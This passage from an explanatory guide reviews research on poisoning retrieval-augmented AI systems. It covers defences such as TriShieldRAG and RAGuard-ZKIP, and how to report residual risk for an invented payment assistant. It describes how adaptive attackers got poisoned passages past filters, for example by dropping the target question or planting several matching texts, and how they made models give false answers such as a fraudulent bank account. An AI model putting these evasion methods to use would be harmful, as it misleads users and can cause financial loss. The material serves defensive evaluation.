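Every original poisoned text for Natural Questions scored exactly 0.5, entirely because it contained the target question. The filter blocks documents that score 0.5 or higher. Without the question, the texts scored between 0.10 and 0.31, and all 500 passed. Removing the question also got every text past the filter on HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

The filter had even less information than its design suggests, because nobody had fitted the embedding test to the knowledge base and the test gave every document a score of zero. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that a working version might change the adaptive result.

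Against the original attack, the filter blocked the poison on 99 of the 100 Natural Questions, so the trust ranking and the panel were barely tested. The attack's 1% success rate therefore reflects the filter's one text comparison and is not evidence that the other two layers work.

### Two layers reading the same passages

The trust ranking and the panel work from the same retrieved passages. If most of those passages support the false answer, both layers are likely to favour it.

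Mohanty and colleagues had expected the consistency score to favour clean passages as long as they were in the majority, which would put the limit at a poison fraction of 0.5. They then measured the fraction at which poisoned passages began to score higher than clean ones:

| Benchmark | Measured threshold | Poisoned passages out of five needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.214 | 2 |
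| HotpotQA | 0.251 | 2 |
| MS MARCO | 0.558 | 3 |

Poisoned passages written for the same question repeat the same claim, so they tend to share more words than clean passages do. MS MARCO is different because its clean passages are web snippets that share a lot of standard wording. The payment assistant's invoices might have a similarly high threshold, but the operator would have to measure it. The researchers proposed a formula based on the overlap within each group of passages, but it failed badly on MS MARCO, where it predicted a value below 0.214.

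In the test of the panel, between zero and five of the five passages that the models read were poisoned. The test used Natural Questions and the adaptive attacker's texts, so the ingestion filter played no part.

| Poisoned passages out of five | Attack success rate | Average agreement | Questions on which the system discarded a clean passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
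| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

Agreement was highest, at 0.96, when the panel gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time. The models came from three companies and had different training, but their errors weren't independent, because they all read the same false passages. Their agreement mainly shows that the passages are consistent with each other.

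The paper overstates its finding when it calls agreement between the models "anti-correlated with correctness". As the number of poisoned passages rose from zero to four, agreement fell and the attack succeeded more often, so disagreement is still a useful warning. But agreement doesn't rule out poisoning, because its level is almost the same when every passage is poisoned as when none is.

Certified voting avoids part of this problem because the model answers from each passage separately. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that isolating passages this way provides more independence than the choice of vendors does.

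### Why the defended system did worse

The extra six percentage points of attack success on Natural Questions are harder to explain. According to Mohanty and colleagues, when the panel disagrees, the system discards the passages with the lowest trust scores, which are the clean ones because the poisoned passages score higher. The second vote, based on the remaining passages, then favours the attacker.

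Their own counts do not fit this explanation well. In the controlled test, the system never discarded a clean passage when three or four of the five passages were poisoned, and it discarded clean passages most often when none were. In those cases, the models had probably phrased the same fact differently, and the system treated this as disagreement.

The panel may be a better explanation. The undefended system used a single model, whereas the defended one let two smaller models outvote Claude. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out that the passages contradicted each other, but lost the vote. Under the adaptive attack, the defended system answered in all four trials that Albert Einstein proposed evolution in 1859, while the undefended system never did. But when asked for the general term for software designed to do damage, the undefended system answered "firewall"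 every time and the defended one never did.

### What the layers cost the attacker

An attacker who knows the defence will choose whichever attack works best against it. The fairest way to measure the defence is therefore to compare the attacker's best attack when the defence is in place with their best attack when it is not.

| Benchmark | Best tested attack, no defence | Best tested attack, TriShieldRAG |
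|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79% (original) | 62% (adaptive) |
| HotpotQA | 89% (original) | 85% (adaptive) |

By this measure, the defence reduced attack success by 17 percentage points on Natural Questions and 4 on HotpotQA, although 4 points on 100 questions could be chance. The defence helped because evading it meant leaving the question out of the poisoned texts, which made them less effective even against an undefended system. The effect was largest on Natural Questions, where success fell from 79% to 56%, probably because fewer of the texts were retrieved. With another retriever, Kumar and Sahaym found that PoisonedRAG's texts filled an average of 4.8 of the top five places with the question included and 2.4 without it.

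Against the adaptive attack, the ingestion filter alone would probably have done as well as all three layers together, or better. The filter blocked nothing, so a system with only that layer should have had the undefended attack success rates of 56% on Natural Questions and 86% on HotpotQA. Adding the trust ranking and the panel raised the rate to 62% on Natural Questions and lowered it by one point on HotpotQA, and used three to six model calls per question instead of one.

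The test also favoured the defender, because the researchers tagged the poisoned documents as untrusted. This gave them a source rating of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary documents, and put every clean passage 0.18 ahead in the trust score. A real system can apply that tag only if it already knows which documents are poisoned. If the attacker used a trusted colleague's account, the source rating would be 1.0, which alone adds 0.45 to the trust score. That is above the cut-off of 0.35, so the trust ranking could never drop the poisoned document.

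The 62% and 85% figures are also each the best result from only two attacks. Mohanty and colleagues did not try CorruptRAG's documents, which present the false answer as an update, or any method that searches for better wording.

### Measuring each layer in RAGuard-ZKIP

A stack's overall success rate doesn't show which layer produced it. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each layer of a two-layer defence, alone and together. The name RAGuard-ZKIP distinguishes this defence from an unrelated filter by Cheng and colleagues, also called RAGuard. ZKIP stands for "Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch". "Zero-knowledge" here means that the ZKIP filter needs no labelled examples of poison, and is unrelated to the term's use in cryptography.

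One layer is a retriever trained on genuine passages and falsified versions of them, so that it learns to rank the genuine ones higher. The other layer, ZKIP, works after retrieval. The model answers from all the passages, then answers again with each passage left out in turn. Each passage gets a score:

anomaly = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH)

Here s is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answers generated with and without the passage, and ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed. The system removes the passage with the highest score before it gives the final answer. With five passages, scoring takes six model calls.

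The main comparison used Natural Questions with 10% of the data poisoned. The attack could have succeeded on only 69 questions, because the retriever returned no poisoned passage for the others.

| Layers in use | Attack success rate | Questions with the correct passage in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 25.9% |
| Trained retriever | 7.2% | 31.9% |
| ZKIP | 0% | 25.9% |
| Both | 0% | 31.4% |

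Kumar and colleagues conclude that ZKIP protects the answers and the trained retriever improves the ranking. The ranking claim is sound, but the evidence that the trained retriever also reduces attacks is weak. A fall from 10.1% to 7.2% on 69 questions means five successful attacks instead of seven, and the trained retriever did worse than the ordinary one at the other three poisoning levels. Converting the published rates back into counts gives 30 successful attacks out of 431 opportunities with the trained retriever and 23 out of 431 without it.

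ZKIP's result of zero successful attacks is more impressive, but the test was easy. The researchers ran each condition once, with at most one poisoned passage per question, and the attack seldom worked even without a defence. They did not test PoisonedRAG's texts. Because no attack succeeded against ZKIP alone, the test also could not show whether the trained retriever would catch anything ZKIP misses.

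Several poisoned passages with the same false answer are a problem because removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call ZKIP "structurally blind" to this and suggest removing passages one after another, but they had not measured how well that works. TriShieldRAG was tested against five matching texts per question, so its poor results can't be compared with ZKIP's perfect ones.

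ZKIP may also overlook a changed number. Kumar and colleagues warn that if a date is off by one year, the two answers can be too similar for ZKIP to detect the difference. The same might be true of answers that differ only in an account number. Like the AV Filter, ZKIP may discard a contract that is the only source of the right number.

### Refusals and an unguarded route

A more complete method is to test every combination of layers. A master's thesis by He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, did this with 150 questions about UK building standards. The system, LightRAG, answers from text passages and from a graph of entities and relationships that software builds from the documents. Three layers give eight combinations, counting the system with no defence:

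- a provenance filter that excludes passages from documents outside an approved list
- a check of the graph's relationships against a fixed table of correct values
- a citation check that withholds an answer if an entailment model cannot confirm it from the cited text

Without a defence, five poisoned passages per question produced the attacker's value on 22% of questions. Six of the seven defended combinations met the thesis's preset target, but every combination with the citation check did so by refusing to answer 69% to 80% of the questions under attack. These combinations also lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy when there was no attack. In the main experiment, the citation check never found that a source contradicted an answer, only that it could not confirm the answer. The provenance filter kept the attack rate low with no measurable loss of accuracy, though a variant with different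 graph settings lost 32 points.

He's thesis reports that the layers interacted too strongly to isolate what each contributed. When a layer that refuses most questions is switched on, few attacks succeed, so the other layers have less to prevent and look less useful. Frequent refusals by the payment assistant could also make the company less safe, because a clerk who can't get an account number from it may search the ticket queue and find the fraudulent notice there.

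The thesis also found a route to the model that none of the layers covered. When LightRAG builds its graph, it writes descriptions of entities and relationships without recording which document they came from. In one test, the provenance filter withheld passages from a genuine amendment that was missing from the approved list, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of 16 cases. Poisoned text reached the model the same way. The payment assistant's saved notes and cached answers could have the same weakness if the filters examine only original documents.

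### When another layer helps

*Semantic Chameleon* summarises the RSB benchmark as showing that combined defences do better than single ones but leave some risk. TriShieldRAG's results on Natural Questions show that adding layers can also make things worse. What matters is how a new layer affects the attacker's best option. If the attacker can choose among several kinds of attack, the success rate against the stack is:

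the largest value, over all attacks a, of r(a) × m(a)

Here r(a) is the success rate of attack a when nothing blocks it, and m(a) is the chance that it gets past every layer. A new layer is useful only if it lowers the largest value of r(a)m(a) across all attacks.

A clustering filter looks for groups of similar passages, while a leave-one-out filter like ZKIP looks for a single passage that changes the answer. In a hypothetical case, each filter stops 90% of the attacks it is designed to catch and none of the others.

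| Filters in use | Five similar tickets | One ticket | Attacker's best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Clustering | 8% | 60% | 60% |
| Leave-one-out | 80% | 6% | 80% |
| Both | 8% | 6% | 8% |

The leave-one-out filter does not help the operator by itself, because the attacker can get past it by sending five tickets. But adding it to the clustering filter reduces the success rate of the attacker's best option from 60% to 8%. The filters use different evidence, so each can catch attacks that evade the other. For example, a group of tickets large enough to get past the leave-one-out filter is exposed to clustering.

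But the attacker could also send two tickets that contain the same account number but are worded quite differently. Clustering may miss them, and removing either one would not change the answer. If this attack succeeds half the time, the attacker's best option again has a 50% success rate. The second filter still helps, but much less than it appears to from the table.

Layering therefore helps most when two conditions hold. The layers must use different evidence, so that passing one doesn't make passing the next more likely. Changing a document to get past one layer must also make it fail another, or make it less likely to be retrieved or believed. If one document can pass every layer without extra effort or loss of effectiveness, the attacker will use it, and the number of layers makes no difference.

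The second condition sometimes holds, because disguised poison can be harder to retrieve. After Kumar and Sahaym removed the target question from their poison and disguised its length, the retriever returned 18% of it on medical documents, 50% on legal contracts and 69% on financial documents. Creating the poison by editing genuine medical passages largely avoided this problem.

An attack on one layer can also leave another unaffected. Deleting the target question hurt RAGuard far more than it did TrustRAG's clustering stage, so the two filters would complement each other against that edit.

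The supplier register and the phone call meet the first condition because better wording affects neither, and the attacker would need a different kind of access to defeat each. They can still fail together if purchasing staff take both the account number and the phone number from the same ticket.

The table shows how two kinds of poison fare against each layer of the payment assistant's defences: an outsider's well-written ticket with a false account number, and a false entry in the supplier register made by an insider or by someone using an employee's account. The false entry passes every layer if a colleague approves it without checking independently and the attacker has already replaced the supplier's phone number.

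| Layer | Evidence it uses | Outsider's ticket | False register entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters at ingestion and retrieval | Wording, embeddings and similarity to other text | Passes | Passes |
| Boundary marking | Which part of the model's input is retrieved data | Passes, because it contains no command | Passes, for the same reason |
| Comparing and voting | The other retrieved passages | Passes if few of them give the true number | Passes if account numbers come only from the register |
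| Citation check | The document that the answer cites | Passes | Passes |
| Restricted sources | Which collection the text is in and who can edit it | Stopped if account numbers come only from the register | Passes |
| Second approval | Whatever the approver checks the entry against | Stopped, unless the approver relies on the ticket | Passes if the approver colludes or does not check independently |
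| Phone call | The supplier's answer | Stopped, unless the caller uses a number from the ticket | Passes if the attacker has changed the phone number on file |

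## Stating residual risk in a security report

Some poisoned documents could still get through whatever layers of defence the company chooses for its payment assistant. The finance manager who decides whether to run the assistant anyway usually relies on a report that someone else wrote. The report therefore has to make clear to the manager which attacks the testers tried, how often those attacks worked and what the testers left out.

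### Who accepts the risk

Guide 73, the risk-management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines residual risk as the risk remaining after risk treatment, and risk acceptance as an informed decision to take a particular risk. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines residual risk as the portion that remains once security measures are in place. ISO's "treatment" is broader than security measures, since an organisation can also treat a risk by insuring against the loss or dropping the activity.

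Only someone with authority can accept residual risk. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, a senior official explicitly accepts the remaining risk by authorising a system to operate. The payment assistant's developers can measure how often a planted ticket changes an answer, but they can't change the payment rules and wouldn't bear the loss, so the decision belongs to finance. To make an informed decision, the finance manager needs to know roughly what could happen and how much the tests leave unknown.

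NIST and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, both warn against assuming that a control eliminates a risk. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, revised in 2025, describes the design of mitigations as ad hoc and fallible because no provably secure learning algorithm exists for many tasks. OWASP says in its 2025 list of the ten main risks to language-model applications that it is unclear whether there is any foolproof way to prevent prompt injection. As Schneider notes in *RAG security*, the list also has an entry for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the part of a system that RAG adds. These documents justify expecting some residual risk, but a company can't determine from them how large its own is.

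### Why "mitigated" and a single rate mislead

Security specialists use "mitigated" to mean that a control has reduced the risk, but many other readers will take it to mean that the problem is solved. The word applies equally to a fall in attack success from 95% to 90% and a fall to zero. A finance manager who reads "RAG poisoning: mitigated" may decide that clerks no longer need to phone suppliers, although those calls may have been preventing most of the losses.

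An attack success rate quoted without its test conditions is more precise but can mislead just as badly. On Natural Questions, one attack succeeded against TriShieldRAG 1% of the time and another 62%, so a report could truthfully quote either figure. Even careful summaries leave out conditions. Schneider's summary of PoisonedRAG includes the five planted documents, the success rate of over 90% and the database of millions, but omits that the system retrieved only five passages.

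### Failures that the defence introduces

A success rate also doesn't show how a defence affected individual questions. Suppose an assistant gives the attacker's account number on 60 of 100 questions without a defence and on 60 with one. The defence may have done nothing, or it may have fixed 20 answers and spoiled 20 others. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) separate these cases by running each question with clean and poisoned passages, each with the defence off and on. The question, the false answer and the model stay the same in all four runs.

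They tested 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, mainly with the small model Llama-3-8B and five retrieved passages. These are the shares of HotpotQA answers that contained the attacker's false answer, with TrustRAG as the defence and one planted passage per question:

| Passages | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17% | 29% |
| Poisoned | 60% | 60% |

Dahal and Xiong calculate three quantities from these runs:

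net reduction N = share of questions prevented − share introduced

clean-side increase H = rate on clean passages with the defence − rate without it

contrast Γ = N + H

TrustRAG prevented the false answer on 20 questions and introduced it on 20 others, so N is zero. H is 12 percentage points, so Γ is also 12 points. Γ measures how much the defence narrows the gap between clean and poisoned runs. Here the gap narrowed only because the answers on clean passages got worse, although a positive Γ looks like progress. Dahal and Xiong therefore recommend reporting all three quantities, along with the absolute rate under attack.

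The false answer appeared in 17% of responses even with no poison present (first cell), perhaps because some HotpotQA questions name two candidates and a correct answer can mention both. Of the 60 poisoned answers that contained it, 46 were newly wrong compared with the clean run, so a tester who skipped the clean run would wrongly attribute all 60 to the attack.

Part of the problem is the counting rule, which treats any mention of the false answer as a successful attack, as PoisonedRAG's does. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed answers, they confirmed 16 of the 20 failures the defence was counted as preventing, but only 6 of the 20 it was counted as introducing. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

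They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the false one. On Natural Questions, with one planted passage per question, the change of rule reversed the ranking of the two main defences:

| Defence | Mentions the false answer | Endorses it, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 42% |
| Keyword aggregation, adapted from RobustRAG | 42% | 20% |
| TrustRAG | 46% | 7% |
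| Prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence | 70% | 55% |

In the last row, the cautionary prompt made the model endorse the false answer more often, raising the rate on HotpotQA from 35% to 61%. It is unclear why. A developer who added such a prompt as an easy fix and recorded the issue as mitigated would have made the system worse.

In a blinded check of 95 answers, the judge's labels matched human labels on 64. It marked most of the others as uncertain, and when it gave a yes or no, it matched on 64 of 69. It also couldn't determine whether TrustRAG's answers to ordinary questions were correct in 147 of 200 HotpotQA cases, so it remains unknown whether TrustRAG's low endorsement rate comes with less accurate answers to those questions. Dahal and Xiong adapted the defences to a common test system, so their results may not match the original software. For an assistant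 that returns account numbers, a tester can avoid most of the judging problem by having a person read every answer that contains the planted number.

### Six rules for reporting a filter test

Kumar and Sahaym propose six reporting rules for filters that run when a user asks a question. Each comes from a problem in their own experiments.

1. Describe the test poison next to every AUROC. The description should include the share of poisoned documents that contain the target question, how far their lengths differ from those of clean documents, and how much the clean lengths vary. Testers should measure the text that the attack actually inserts, because the archived PoisonedRAG passages lack the question that its code adds.
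2. Remove at least two giveaways from the poison, one at a time, and report the changes that made no difference. A change of length also needs a placebo, such as filler with its words shuffled.
3. Report the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold the operator would deploy. If the filter outputs probabilities, report how accurate they are at the level of poisoning it will face in use.
4. Give the number of distinct scores the filter produced. If nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, almost any threshold gives the same decisions, and the test cannot show that one threshold is better than another.
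5. Compare filters at the same false-positive rate, or over a range of stated costs. Kumar and Sahaym call a filter that misses nothing but blocks over half of the clean documents "a closed door".
6. For each successful evasion, report whether the retriever still returned the altered document and whether it still contained the false claim.

The second rule is needed because testing only one change can give the wrong impression. Deleting the target question raised the miss rate of Kumar and Sahaym's own filter by 42 percentage points on financial documents and by less than one point on medical ones. Matching the length of clean documents raised it by 98 points on medical documents and by about one on financial ones. A perplexity filter missed 36% of medical poison padded with ordinary prose but none when the padding was shuffled as a placebo, so the fluent wording caused the misses, not the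 extra length.

The costs in the fifth rule are a management decision. Let ρ be the cost of missing a poisoned document divided by the cost of blocking a legitimate one, and let p be the probability that a document is poisoned. Passing the document has an expected cost of pρ and blocking it costs 1 − p, in units of one wrongly blocked document. Blocking is the cheaper choice when:

p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

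If missing a poisoned notice costs 20 times as much as blocking a genuine one, the filter should block anything with at least a 4.8% chance of being poisoned. Kumar and Sahaym treat this cost ratio, ρ, as an input from governance, so finance should choose it for the payment assistant. The formula also needs calibrated probabilities, and those from their own filter were badly wrong after they lengthened the poisoned medical text.

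These rules cover one kind of filter. A report on a whole assistant also needs the four matched runs, because even an excellent filter can remove the only passage with the right answer.

### What a small test can show

If one of 100 test attacks succeeds, the observed rate is 1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

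No successes in 100 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The upper limit is the rate p at which a run of 100 failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

The table applies the same methods to other results. For zero successes it gives this one-sided limit, and otherwise the usual two-sided interval.

| Successful attacks | True rates compatible with the result |
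|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | Up to 14% |
| 0 of 100 | Up to 3.0% |
| 0 of 300 | Up to 1.0% |
| 1 of 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 10 of 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% |

The chance of at least one successful attack also grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

An observed rate of 1 in 100 is far too imprecise for that calculation. Its interval puts the chance of success within 100 attempts anywhere from 2.5% to 99.6%. Real attempts also aren't independent, as the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 showed, so a tester who expects repeated attacks should run repeated attacks.

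The 100 trials in a test also need to be reasonably independent. Asking one question 100 times mainly measures the randomness in the model's answers to that question and reveals little about the other 899 suppliers. Using different questions that share poisoned passages causes a milder version of the same problem. Dahal and Xiong used questions that shared planted passages in groups of ten, so they estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole groups.

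### Attacks outside the interval

An interval describes uncertainty only about the attack the testers ran, and adding trials does not extend it to attacks they left out. For example, Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that examine the retriever's scores for the five returned passages and make the system refuse to answer if the scores look abnormal. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, each detector stopped 59 of the 60 responses containing the false answer, at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. The 95% interval for that proportion is roughly 91% to 100%.

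With five planted passages per question, the same detectors at the same thresholds stopped none of the 96 responses that gave the false answer. A single planted passage probably stands out because it matches the question much better than the rest, whereas five leave no ordinary passages for comparison. The extra passages also raised the number of responses with the false answer from 60 to 96, though in all 96 cases at least one planted passage could produce the false answer by itself.

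Testing only a weak version of an attack can mislead readers as much as leaving the attack out. Dahal and Xiong also tried splitting a false answer between a planted passage and a legitimate one. The false answer appeared on 27 of 311 questions (8.7%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 12%), and only 7 of those cases needed both passages. The split attack in *InceptionRAG*, which used two planted documents, tuned phrases and a different model, succeeded on 90% of HotpotQA questions. A report that gave only the 8.7% figure for split attacks would badly understate the risk from an attacker who had read *InceptionRAG*.

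The remedy is to list the attacks the testers did not try. Kumar and Sahaym do this in their threat model, which excludes any fluent falsehood from a source with legitimate provenance. A purchasing employee could write such a falsehood, so nobody should use Kumar and Sahaym's results to reassure a company about its insiders.

### Rewriting a published result

In March 2026, a public lab reported that five layers of defence had cut the success rate of a poisoning attack from 95% to 10%. Its author, posting as aminerj, described the test in a Hacker News discussion, *Document poisoning in RAG systems*. A conference profile on Sched identifies the maintainer of the labs as Amine Raji, a security consultant. The attacker added three documents to a knowledge base of five, giving a company's revenue as $8.3 million instead of $24.7 million. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, also received the correct document,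 but the planted ones described the correct figure as an error and cited approval from the chief financial officer.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Hardened prompt alone | 85% |
| Embedding anomaly detection alone | 20% |
| All five layers | 10% |

According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, sanitising documents at ingestion had no effect by itself.

Neither the discussion nor the summary gives the number of runs. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which fits 20 runs but also other numbers. With 20 runs, 10% means two successes, with an interval of 1% to 32%, and 20% means four, with an interval of 6% to 44%, so the apparent benefit of the other four layers could easily be chance. With 100 runs, the interval around 10% would be 5% to 18%.

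The author described the five-document collection as the best case for the attacker and said a larger one would need proportionally more poisoned documents. The second claim looks doubtful, because PoisonedRAG succeeded with five planted texts in a collection of 21 million passages. The number of legitimate documents that answer the same question matters more, as Zhang and colleagues found when they added correct texts to their benchmark. *Semantic Chameleon* offers exploratory evidence that the make-up of a collection affects both how feasible an attack is and how hard it is to detect.

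A tiny collection may also make the defence look more effective than it is. The author explained that the detector looks for documents that arrive together and have very similar embeddings, and the attack planted three such documents at once. A single planted ticket among 100,000 documents would have neither feature. One participant in the discussion objected that legitimate documents, such as many interviews with the same person, often overlap heavily. Without a false-positive rate, nobody can judge how serious that problem is. The author suggested that 10% might be a lower bound, because he had used a setting that makes the model's answers less random.

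Little of this survives in summaries. The one that opens *How to Secure RAG APIs*, by Innocent (2026), an article from the software company Apidog, gives the same 95% and 20% as figures for RAG systems in general. It doesn't mention five documents. A fairer statement would be:

> In a demonstration on a five-document knowledge base, an attacker who could add three documents made a small model report a false revenue figure in 95% of runs. Embedding anomaly detection reduced this to 20%, and five layers of defence together reduced it to 10%. The author did not report the number of runs or the false-positive rate. The result does not cover attacks that add a single document, add documents on different days or edit existing ones, and does not estimate the risk in a larger knowledge base.

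This is much longer than "95% to 10%", but it lets a reader see that the lab demonstrates a mechanism and provides little evidence of how well the defence would work elsewhere.

### A model finding for the payment assistant

The finding below applies the same approach to the payment assistant. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the finding | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Finding | One support ticket can make the assistant give a false bank account for a supplier |
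| Attacker and access | Anyone who can file a ticket, including 900 suppliers. The attacker knows which controls are running but has no employee account |
| Controls present | Filters at ingestion and retrieval; retrieved text marked as data; an assistant that can't make payments; a phone call to the supplier before any payment of £1,000 or more |
| Attacks tested | For each of 100 suppliers, one false notice of new bank details, which a tester who knew the controls rewrote once. In a separate test, one hidden instruction per supplier |
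| Result | False notices: the assistant gave the attacker's account for 12 of 100 suppliers (95% interval 6% to 20%), compared with 58 with the filters and marking off. These controls prevented 49 false answers and introduced 3. Hidden instructions: 0 of 100 (true rate up to 3%). A person read every answer |
| Effect on genuine documents | The filters blocked 9 of 300 genuine notices of new bank details (3%, interval 1.4% to 5.6%). With no planted tickets, the assistant gave the right account for 92 of 100 suppliers, compared with 97 with the filters and marking off |
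| Not tested | Several tickets about one supplier; repeated attempts; attachments; false entries in the wiki or supplier register; stolen employee accounts |
| Consequence | Payments under £1,000 could go to the attacker until the supplier complains. At four a week for 30 days, the loss could reach about £17,000 |
| Likelihood | Unknown. Finance received six fraudulent notices of new bank details by email last year, so fraudsters do target the company. Nobody has checked old tickets for similar notices |
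| Owner | Head of finance operations |
| Decision | Reduce the risk. By 30 November, the assistant will take account numbers only from the supplier register. Until then, clerks will phone the supplier before paying any account for the first time. The owner accepts the remaining risk until that date |
| Retest if | The model, retriever, prompt or filter threshold changes; the assistant gains a new document source or tool; more people get write access; researchers publish an attack that the test did not cover; a false account number reaches a clerk. Otherwise, retest after six months |

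The result should be read alongside the list of untested cases. The 12% rate is for a single ticket about one supplier. If that rate applied independently to ten suppliers, an attacker who filed one ticket about each would have a 72% chance of getting at least one false account into an answer.

The developers should investigate the three introduced failures separately. For instance, a filter may have removed the contract and left the ticket, which they could fix without waiting for the larger change. The five-point drop in correct accounts on ordinary questions also matters, because clerks may return to the ticket queue as a result.

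The acceptance has an end date because temporary arrangements tend to become permanent. If purchasing misses the deadline, the owner has to decide again whether to accept the risk. The retest conditions are needed because the 12% applies only to the system as tested, and even a better model may respond differently to the same ticket.

### Scoring severity when the likelihood is unknown

Many report templates require one severity score, often from a grid of likelihood against impact. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* divides likelihood into the chance that someone attempts the attack and the chance that an attempt causes harm. The company's test helps estimate only the second, so writing "12%" in the likelihood box would confuse the two.

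It would also be wrong to rate the risk "low" because nobody has documented such a theft, since one could be mistaken for ordinary invoice fraud. But scoring every unknown as "high" makes the scores useless for deciding what to fix first.

The clearest solution is to score the consequence and the ease of attack, mark the likelihood as unknown, and show how the decision depends on it. Suppose that restricting account numbers to the supplier register costs £5,000 a year. If a successful ticket loses £17,000 and 12% of tickets succeed, each attempt has an expected cost of:

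0.12 × £17,000 = £2,040

The restriction would then pay for itself at about 2.5 attempts a year, or between 1.5 and 5 at the ends of the interval. Nobody knows how many attempts there are, but six fraudulent notices arrived by email last year. If half of them had come through the ticket queue instead, the restriction would probably have been worth its cost. The calculation assumes that the clerk always pays the false account, which overstates the loss, and that no attempt loses more than £17,000, which understates it. The finance manager can change either assumption.

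If the template requires a single score, the report can give one for each assumed rate of attack, such as medium for one attempt a year and high for one a month. A finance manager can question these more easily than an unexplained "medium". The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which many organisations use for software flaws, avoids part of the problem because its base score rates a flaw's severity without estimating how often anyone will attack it. A company that uses such a score still has to consider the likelihood separately.

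### Whether a frank report helps attackers

Some managers will object that this finding could help thieves, and they are partly right. A dishonest supplier could exploit the statement "Payments under £1,000 need no phone call", and an insider could use a list of untested routes to decide where to look for weaknesses.

However, most of what the owner needs would not help an attacker much. The finding gives the type of document, the success rate and the consequence, but not the wording of any planted ticket, the filter's threshold or the changes that got a ticket past it. Testers can keep those details in a restricted appendix for the developers. Kumar and Sahaym assume, as security researchers usually do, that the attacker already knows the algorithm and its thresholds. A defence that works only while its weaknesses stay secret is fragile, since former employees know them and outsiders can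 discover some by filing tickets.

Delaying wider disclosure protects the company better than describing the finding vaguely. The company can tell the owner at once, introduce the phone call for accounts it hasn't paid before, and then share the finding more widely. Once the call is in place, an attacker gains little from knowing about the £1,000 limit.

A 12% success rate may also alarm clients when a competitor claims to have "mitigated" the same risk. The report can reduce the alarm by stating what limits the damage, in this case the phone call and the planned change to the register. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra sets a precedent for publishing uncomfortable numbers, giving an 8.5% rate of successful attacks within 15 attempts for a product the company sells. A client's version can omit the restricted details, but it should keep the success rate, the interval and the main untested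 cases, because clients who send their own documents to the assistant or act on its answers also have a risk to accept.
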